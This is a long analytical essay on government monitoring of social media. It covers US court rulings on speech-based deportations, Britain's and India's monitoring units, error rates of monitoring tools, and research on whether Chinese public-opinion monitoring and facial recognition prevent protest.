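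Another court went further in August 2026, when Judge Noël Wise in California held that the Trump administration's policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional. "Freedom of speech belongs to the people," Wise wrote, according to Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*. The policies had silenced critics of Israel, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). A judge in Washington also temporarily blocked a visa policy aimed at people who work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

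None of this is final. In a similar case brought by university professors, the government filed a further brief with a federal appeals court on 29 October (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Government's Response and Reply*, 2026). The Knight Institute is also suing for records that would explain why a White House office approved a rule requiring people to disclose their social media accounts after rejecting a nearly identical one.

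### Britain's unit and India's tender

Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019 inside the government's digital and culture department, looked for false claims online, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic. It paid Logically, an AI company, more than £1 million to help. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, a report based on documents obtained through freedom of information requests and individuals' requests for their own government-held data. The documents showed that government units had recorded comments by politicians, journalists and academics who criticised pandemic policy, including the Conservative MP David Davis.

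The government replied that the unit looked for narratives and trends in public posts, had never tracked individuals, and banned staff from referring posts by journalists or politicians to the platforms. Both accounts can be largely true. A report on the narrative that lockdowns do more harm than good will naturally quote the best-known people who say so, and the government then holds a record of their opinions even if it never set out to track them.

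Unlike a Chinese propaganda department, the unit could not order a platform to remove a post. It could only ask the platform to review the post under the platform's own rules. Still, the unit's parent department was drafting Britain's online safety law at the time, so platforms had a reason to stay on good terms with it. The government later renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team. Kiowa County Press mentions a newer British police unit that scans online discussion of immigration and unrest, which critics accuse of blurring the line between public safety and political policing.

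India's plan was closer to the Chinese model. In April 2018 a state-owned company invited bids for a "social media communication hub" for the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. The ministry wanted software to monitor the main platforms, sort posts by sentiment, and build comprehensive profiles of the people who drove discussion. The company also asked in the tender how the government might shape opinion and encourage nationalist feeling, so the hub would have combined monitoring with propaganda.

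Mahua Moitra, an opposition legislator, challenged the plan in the Supreme Court. In July one of the judges said it would be like creating a surveillance state. On 3 August, before the court had ruled, the government's lawyer announced that the ministry was withdrawing the plan, so the judges never decided whether such a hub would be legal. A Chinese citizen who objected to a propaganda department's tender would have no comparable court to go to.

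### Wrong people and misread posts

Agencies keep repeating the DARPA tool's mistake of connecting a person with someone else's account. The error is easy to overlook because it hardly changes the totals. In a hypothetical example, a tool picks the wrong account for 15 per cent of 10,000 visa applicants, and one account in 500 contains something alarming. Twenty applicants have therefore written alarming posts, but the tool misses about three of them because it is looking at strangers' harmless accounts. It also wrongly flags about three other applicants because of what strangers wrote. The agency still ends up with about 20 alarming accounts, which is the correct total, but about three of them belong to the wrong people.

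Threats are also hard to tell from jokes or insults. ICE asked bidders to look for signs that a person might carry out a threat, such as references to violence or "empathy" with a group that has violent tendencies. Many song lyrics and angry jokes would meet these criteria. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, said they had been rude about ICE but had posted "nothing that comes close to true threats". Her clients may not be typical, because people who had made serious threats might go to a criminal defence lawyer instead.

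Threats are harder to recognise in foreign languages. ICE asked its vendor to translate threats it found in other languages, but this helps only if the software or an analyst has already recognised the threat in the original. According to Brewminate, a government press release gave four examples of death threats against ICE officers. One was an unclear Spanish-language TikTok that could conceivably have been a threat.

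### The case for monitoring

Governments have good reasons to read public posts. ICE told bidders that online hostility had led to physical attacks on its buildings and its employees' homes. *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019) quotes the border agency as saying it reads public posts to protect its staff and buildings from violence and natural disasters. If someone posts an officer's address and the time of a planned attack, few people would want the police to ignore it.

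Evidence that the tools prevent attacks is much weaker. DHS says that death threats against ICE officers have risen by 8,000 per cent since Donald Trump returned to office, but it declined to give reporters the annual count. A rise of that size could be from one threat a year to 81, or from 100 to 8,100. Even the full count wouldn't show whether monitoring prevented any attacks.

The evidence is better for disasters. Researchers at the US Geological Survey tested a simple program that monitored Twitter for sudden increases in the word "earthquake" in several languages. Over five months it detected 48 earthquakes, most of them within two minutes, and raised two false alarms. The survey's catalogue listed more than 5,000 earthquakes for the same period, so the program detected only those that many people felt. The researchers could measure its accuracy because seismometers had recorded the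 actual earthquakes. There is no comparable record of which angry people would have attacked an ICE office, but DHS could still publish how many of its alerts led to a criminal charge or conviction.

### Compared with China

American agencies have loose legal authority to monitor social media. According to DHS training slides, no law explicitly covers the department's use of social media, so each use must serve a mission the law already gives it. Two general laws, the Privacy Act of 1974 and the E-Government Act of 2002, protect people whose data the government holds. The larger difference from China is the constitutional right to free speech, which judges have enforced against the president's policies.

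China also publishes many tenders for monitoring services, so disclosure differs less than one might expect. But nobody in China can investigate a department from the inside and publish an account of its failures, as the DHS inspectors did. ICE counts its critics' accusations, but the critics can still repeat them in the press and in court.

American platforms can refuse to help the government monitor posts. In 2016 the ACLU's northern California branch published records showing that Geofeedia, a company that let police search posts by location, had promoted its product as a way to monitor protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then cut off its access to their data. ICE can't order a platform to bury a post the way Hangzhou's cyberspace office did after Li Wenliang's death, but DHS can demand the author's identity. It has sent subpoenas to do so, which it says were part of investigations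 into threats and the publication of officers' personal details.

For foreigners living in the United States, the difference from China is smaller. A government that can deport people can pressure them without controlling any platform, and a student who fears losing a visa may delete a post without being asked. The appeals court in the professors' case must now consider how far the Constitution protects such a student.

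Even the written safeguards don't always work. The E-Government Act requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of a new system before they use it. CSIS's *The Cybersecurity Risk at the Heart of Federal Immigration Enforcement* argues that ICE has moved since early 2025 towards exempting whole categories of systems, and that it collects data much faster than anyone can audit it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, EPIC has sued DHS for quietly dropping privacy policies, including one on face recognition. Courts are also slow. The unions waited almost a year for permission to argue their case. Less than two weeks after they got it, Kimery reported that ICE had a new contract with Hootsuite.

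## Does monitoring prevent protest?

Chinese officials buy public opinion monitoring partly because they hope to stop online anger from turning into street protest. Researchers disagree about whether this works. Ong thinks it does, and says vendors prevent "online mass incidents" before anyone gathers offline by letting some discussion continue and stopping the rest. Ong expects control to become more precise and pre-emptive for as long as companies can profit from it.

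Other researchers emphasise the role of people. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, accepts that AI can reduce the Party's need for police officers, but regards human unpredictability as its lasting weakness, especially when officials' mistakes cause economic or personal distress. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Party's control rests mainly on police, neighbourhood officials and a very large number of informants, with technology in support.

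Both sides could be right about different events. Monitoring might stop many local disputes from growing but fail when something angers people in every city at once.

### Protests that never happened

The disagreement is hard to settle because a protest that monitoring prevented leaves no record. Suppose two cities each have 15 protests in a year. One bought monitoring software, and its officials prevented five more protests by acting on alerts. The other bought no software, but its residents had less to complain about. Comparing the two totals would suggest that the software had no effect. Vendors, meanwhile, can claim credit for any quiet month, whether or not their software caused it.

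To measure whether monitoring prevents protest, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without it, or the same places before and after their governments bought it. Nobody appears to have published such a study of public opinion monitoring, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions.

### Do posts give warning?

Monitoring can prevent a protest only if the warning comes in time. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media*, looked for such warnings in 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which a company had downloaded. They listed 545 large protests, strikes and similar events reported by Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster. For each event, they counted the posts with related keywords from the prefecture where it took place.

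| Average posts per prefecture | Ordinary day | Day before | Day of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
| Protests | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
| Violent conflicts | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Anti-Japan demonstrations | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accidents | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

The mine accidents are a check on the dates. Nobody can discuss an accident before it happens, so a rise in discussion the day before would have meant the dates were wrong, but there was no such rise.

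The three economists then imagined a crude alarm that goes off whenever anyone in a prefecture uses one of the keywords. From 2010 to 2012, it would have gone off the day before 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japan demonstrations. But the strike alarm would have gone off on 104,241 of the 346,020 prefecture-days, or 30 per cent. Only about one in 900 of these alarms would have come the day before a listed strike. An average prefecture would have had an alarm on 110 days a year, and a listed strike would have followed the next day about once in eight years.

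This makes the alarm look worse than it was, because the list was incomplete. When Qin and colleagues read the strike posts from the 100 busiest prefecture-days, they found 23 strikes that were on the list and 14 that weren't. Checking the alarms by hand would also have taken little work.

The test also makes advance warning look easier than it is. The researchers chose strikes and anti-Japan demonstrations because censors were less likely to delete posts about them, so the results may not hold for more sensitive events. They also worked with a finished archive, for which the company had downloaded posts from the least popular accounts only once a week, too late for a warning the day before. Few people announced strikes in advance. In a random sample of 1,000 posts with strike keywords, 312 were about strikes. Of these, 178 described a strike in progress and only five mentioned a future one.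 Some strikes may already have begun on a small scale the day before the recorded date.

Even a good warning helps officials only if they can act on it. In spring 2013 people in Chengdu called on Weibo for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a plant making paraxylene, a chemical used in plastics. The city government saw the posts, declared that Saturday and Sunday working days, and ordered students to be in school. A few hundred people came, while more than 10,000 people in Kunming protested against a similar plant on the same day. This is a good example of what Ong describes, though Kunming's residents may simply have been angrier.

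In Maoming, a city on the southern coast, officials had almost no time to act before a protest in 2014. Around midnight on 29 March, a few internet users noticed that an online encyclopedia had changed its rating of paraxylene's danger from low to high. Hundreds of people assembled the next morning. One of them posted pictures on Weibo at 8.38, too late for an analyst to predict the protest from them. Tens of thousands more people joined, and police used tear gas.

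Monitoring could also prevent protests by helping governments remove their causes, such as corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared 200 officials charged with corruption with 480 similar officials who were not. Two to seven months before the charges, the charged officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also mentioned corruption, and the others in 0.4. If the central government had investigated every official with at least one such post, it would have investigated 192 people, including 67 of the 200 who were charged.

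That rule would do much worse in practice, because nearly three in ten officials in the sample faced charges. If only one official in 100 deserved them, then among 10,000 officials the rule would pick out about 34 of the 100 guilty ones and about 2,600 innocent ones. An anti-corruption office could still use the list as a starting point. Some officials in the sample who escaped charges may also have been corrupt.

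### How one protest leads to another

Local protests rarely threaten the Party unless they spread. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), the same economists, Qin, Strömberg and Wu, studied how protests spread. They measured how closely two cities were linked by counting how often people in one reposted messages from the other on subjects unrelated to protest. They tested whether protests spread between closely linked cities more often after Weibo began in 2009 than before.

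Protests spread more widely with Weibo, despite the censorship. Before Weibo, the largest wave of protests in a single week reached cities with about 4 per cent of China's population. The economists estimate that without Weibo, the largest wave by 2013 would have reached 11 cities with 6 per cent of the population. With Weibo, it reached 28 cities with about 15 per cent. They also put the chance of a wave in 40 or more cities that year at one in 20. Their evidence is weaker for strikes, where the result depended on the method they used.

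Weibo spread protest, but not by telling people where to meet. In a random sample of 1,000 posts with protest keywords, only 15 called for action, and only two of those gave a time and place. People reposted those 15 a total of 15 times, but they reposted the 164 posts that discussed the causes of protests 3,389 times. Qin and colleagues think readers either took the news as a sign that protesting had become less risky or shared the anger.

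Anger also spread from one cause to another. On 18 January 2013 a worker in Guangzhou put on a bomb vest to demand unpaid wages and later set it off, killing one person. Weibo users in nine closely linked cities were the first to repost the news, and three of those cities had protests within two days. Workers in Shanghai detained 18 managers over new labour rules, residents of Shenzhen marched against a polluting factory, and villagers in Shanwei demanded their land back. Large cities have many protests, so the timing may be a coincidence, but the economists found the same pattern across the whole period.

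These results suggest that a monitoring office serving one place would have trouble anticipating protests that spread from elsewhere. Its keyword rules usually include the name of the place, so a wage dispute in Guangzhou would not set off an alert in Shanghai. The additional protests also came within about two days, leaving little time to respond. The central government can monitor every city at once, but removing calls to gather would not be enough to stop protests from spreading. According to Qin and colleagues, censors would also have to delete posts about the causes of protests and people's feelings about them, and the government would lose information it wants.

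### November 2022

China's protests of November 2022 are the best-known case in which monitoring failed to prevent protest. Small protests were already common. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights, recorded 668 "dissent events" in China between June and September, 95 per cent of them offline (Washington Times, 2022). In October, days before a Party congress, a man named Peng Lifa hung banners criticising Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing.

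On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had trapped the residents, but officials denied this. Over the next three days people held vigils and protests in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities. A photograph published by Freedom House shows a crowd that had gathered in Beijing to mourn the dead holding up blank sheets of paper. Journal of Democracy calls the protests against the Covid policy the largest in a generation.

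By then thousands of offices had been buying monitoring for years. They probably did not lack information, since posts about the fire were everywhere. But the crowds gathered outside Urumqi, where the fire was, many of the protesters had no organisers to detain, and the blank sheets of paper used in the protests contained no keywords. This supports Weber's argument about official blunders, because a single policy had upset people in every province at the same time.

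Police were much better at finding people after the protests, and within days they were phoning those who had been nearby. One man in Beijing, who had covered his face, told the New York Times that police called him because his phone had been in the area. Officers also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. This work required phone records, cameras and the power to question people. Software that reads public posts would have added little.

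The government dropped most of the Covid restrictions that had caused the protests in early December. There have been no protests on the same scale since. Ong could reasonably count this as evidence for better control, but the end of the restrictions could also explain it.

### What protest counts can show

Protest counts rose for several years and then fell sharply. If monitoring prevented most protests, we might expect them to fall as the software improved. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) counted 5,343 events in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. For April to June 2026, Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) counted 846, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the latest figure as 948 for July to September, a fall of 33 per cent but still about ten a day.

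Freedom House does not think that protest itself fell by nearly half. It finds events through news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, with the help of a machine-learning program, so it misses anything that censors remove before it looks. On 12 February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to take down or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin fell by half after the order.

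Censorship probably caused much of the fall, but the figures don't prove it, because posts about protests would also become rarer if there were fewer protests. Halving the number of posts also need not halve the number of protests counted. If three people post videos of the same protest and each video has an even chance of surviving, at least one survives seven times in eight, so Freedom House would usually still find the protest. The count would fall by half only if most protests had a single post, or if censors removed all the posts about a protest together. The timing is better evidence of censorship, because Freedom House saw a similar lasting drop after a censorship campaign in early 2024.

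The February order also involves the trade-off Qin and colleagues described. Removing angry posts may slow the spread of protest, but it leaves the government's own vendors with fewer posts to collect.

Most of the recorded protests are local and economic. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44 per cent of them, often over unpaid wages on building sites, and homeowners led 27 per cent. Officials can use monitoring software to learn that a developer has stopped building a block of flats, but the software can't get the flats finished. 吳 also reports that protests over land seizures and forced moves rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

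Early police action can make a protest bigger. In August 2025 hundreds of people in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested over what they saw as a weak official response to the violent bullying of a girl. Police cracked down, and thousands came out that evening. Freedom House says posts about the events appeared faster than censors could delete them. In June 2026 people in Chongqing protested outside the home of a man accused of killing cats and dogs he had adopted. Police detained some of them on the first day. The arrests drew more people, and the protest lasted four days.

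Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or animal led hundreds of people to protest. Its conclusion that any individual tragedy could set off such a protest goes further than the evidence, because a list of large protests leaves out the tragedies after which officials apologised or made arrests and nobody protested.

### The facial recognition study

The best causal evidence about AI and protest in China concerns facial recognition cameras. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang, Noam Yuchtman and their co-authors examined almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them with records of unrest. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* summarises the results. Police and other security offices bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area, while purchases of AI for other purposes did not change.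 Places that had bought facial recognition for security were less likely to have unrest later.

The second result might not be an effect of the purchases, because offices buy after unusually bad periods, when unrest would probably have subsided anyway. The economists partly addressed this by using the weather. People protest more on fine days, but the study found that this increase was smaller in places with more facial recognition. Offices don't buy cameras based on future weather, so this is fairly strong evidence that the purchases had an effect.

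One weakness of the study is its data on unrest, which comes from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. Qin and colleagues considered using GDELT for their own work on protests and found its Chinese data "extremely noisy". Random errors would mostly make a real effect harder to detect. But if the cities that buy the most surveillance also keep the most protests out of the news, their unrest would seem to fall even if it didn't.

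We also can't assume that text analytics has the same effect as facial recognition. Facial recognition matches pictures of the same person, and a match is either right or wrong. It deters people because they can see the cameras and lose their anonymity in a crowd. Software that reads posts has to predict which complaint will grow, and most people never learn that a vendor collected theirs. Local governments that bought facial recognition also bought better cameras and moved more police to desk jobs, so some of the effect may have come from the additional desk staff, as Pei would expect.

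Researchers could run a similar study on opinion monitoring by comparing the dates of contracts with later protests. They would need to correct the protest counts for censorship, and the procurement notices have large gaps, but the study would test Ong's claim much more directly than any existing evidence does.

### Does fear do the work?

Fear may keep people at home even if no official ever reads an alert. This effect is separate from early warning. Civicus Monitor reports that Peng Lifa received a nine-year sentence on charges including arson and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". A person who knows of that sentence has a reason not to hang a banner, however well the local monitoring system works.

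Evidence on how much people censor themselves is mixed. Nine in ten respondents to the 2022 survey admitted to some self-censorship, but Qin and colleagues (2017) found little sign of fear among people who had already posted about protests. About a third of those users stopped posting on political and social subjects within their next five such posts, compared with 38 per cent of all users in the data. Those who had posted about protests also didn't seem to use special accounts for sensitive subjects. But the data don't include people who never dared to post. The posts date from 2009 to 2013, when many users could still post anonymously, and people have more reason to be careful now.

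Fear has not stopped people with urgent grievances from protesting. Freedom House found evidence of repression, such as arrests or violence, in 48 per cent of protests by small business owners since January 2025, up from 39 per cent before. Despite the repression and the censorship campaign, the number of these protests rose from 64 in the first half of 2025 to 81 in the first half of 2026. Shopkeepers who can't pay the rent may protest anyway because they feel they have little left to lose.

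Other people express discontent in ways the software can't flag. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* counts "lying flat", or working as little as possible, as a form of defiance alongside protest. Protesters can also plan in private. Staff of China Labor Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that recorded strikes, told Qin and colleagues in 2018 that strikers usually arranged the details by private message and used Weibo to attract attention. A vendor that reads only public posts might therefore not learn of a strike until the strikers choose to publicize it.
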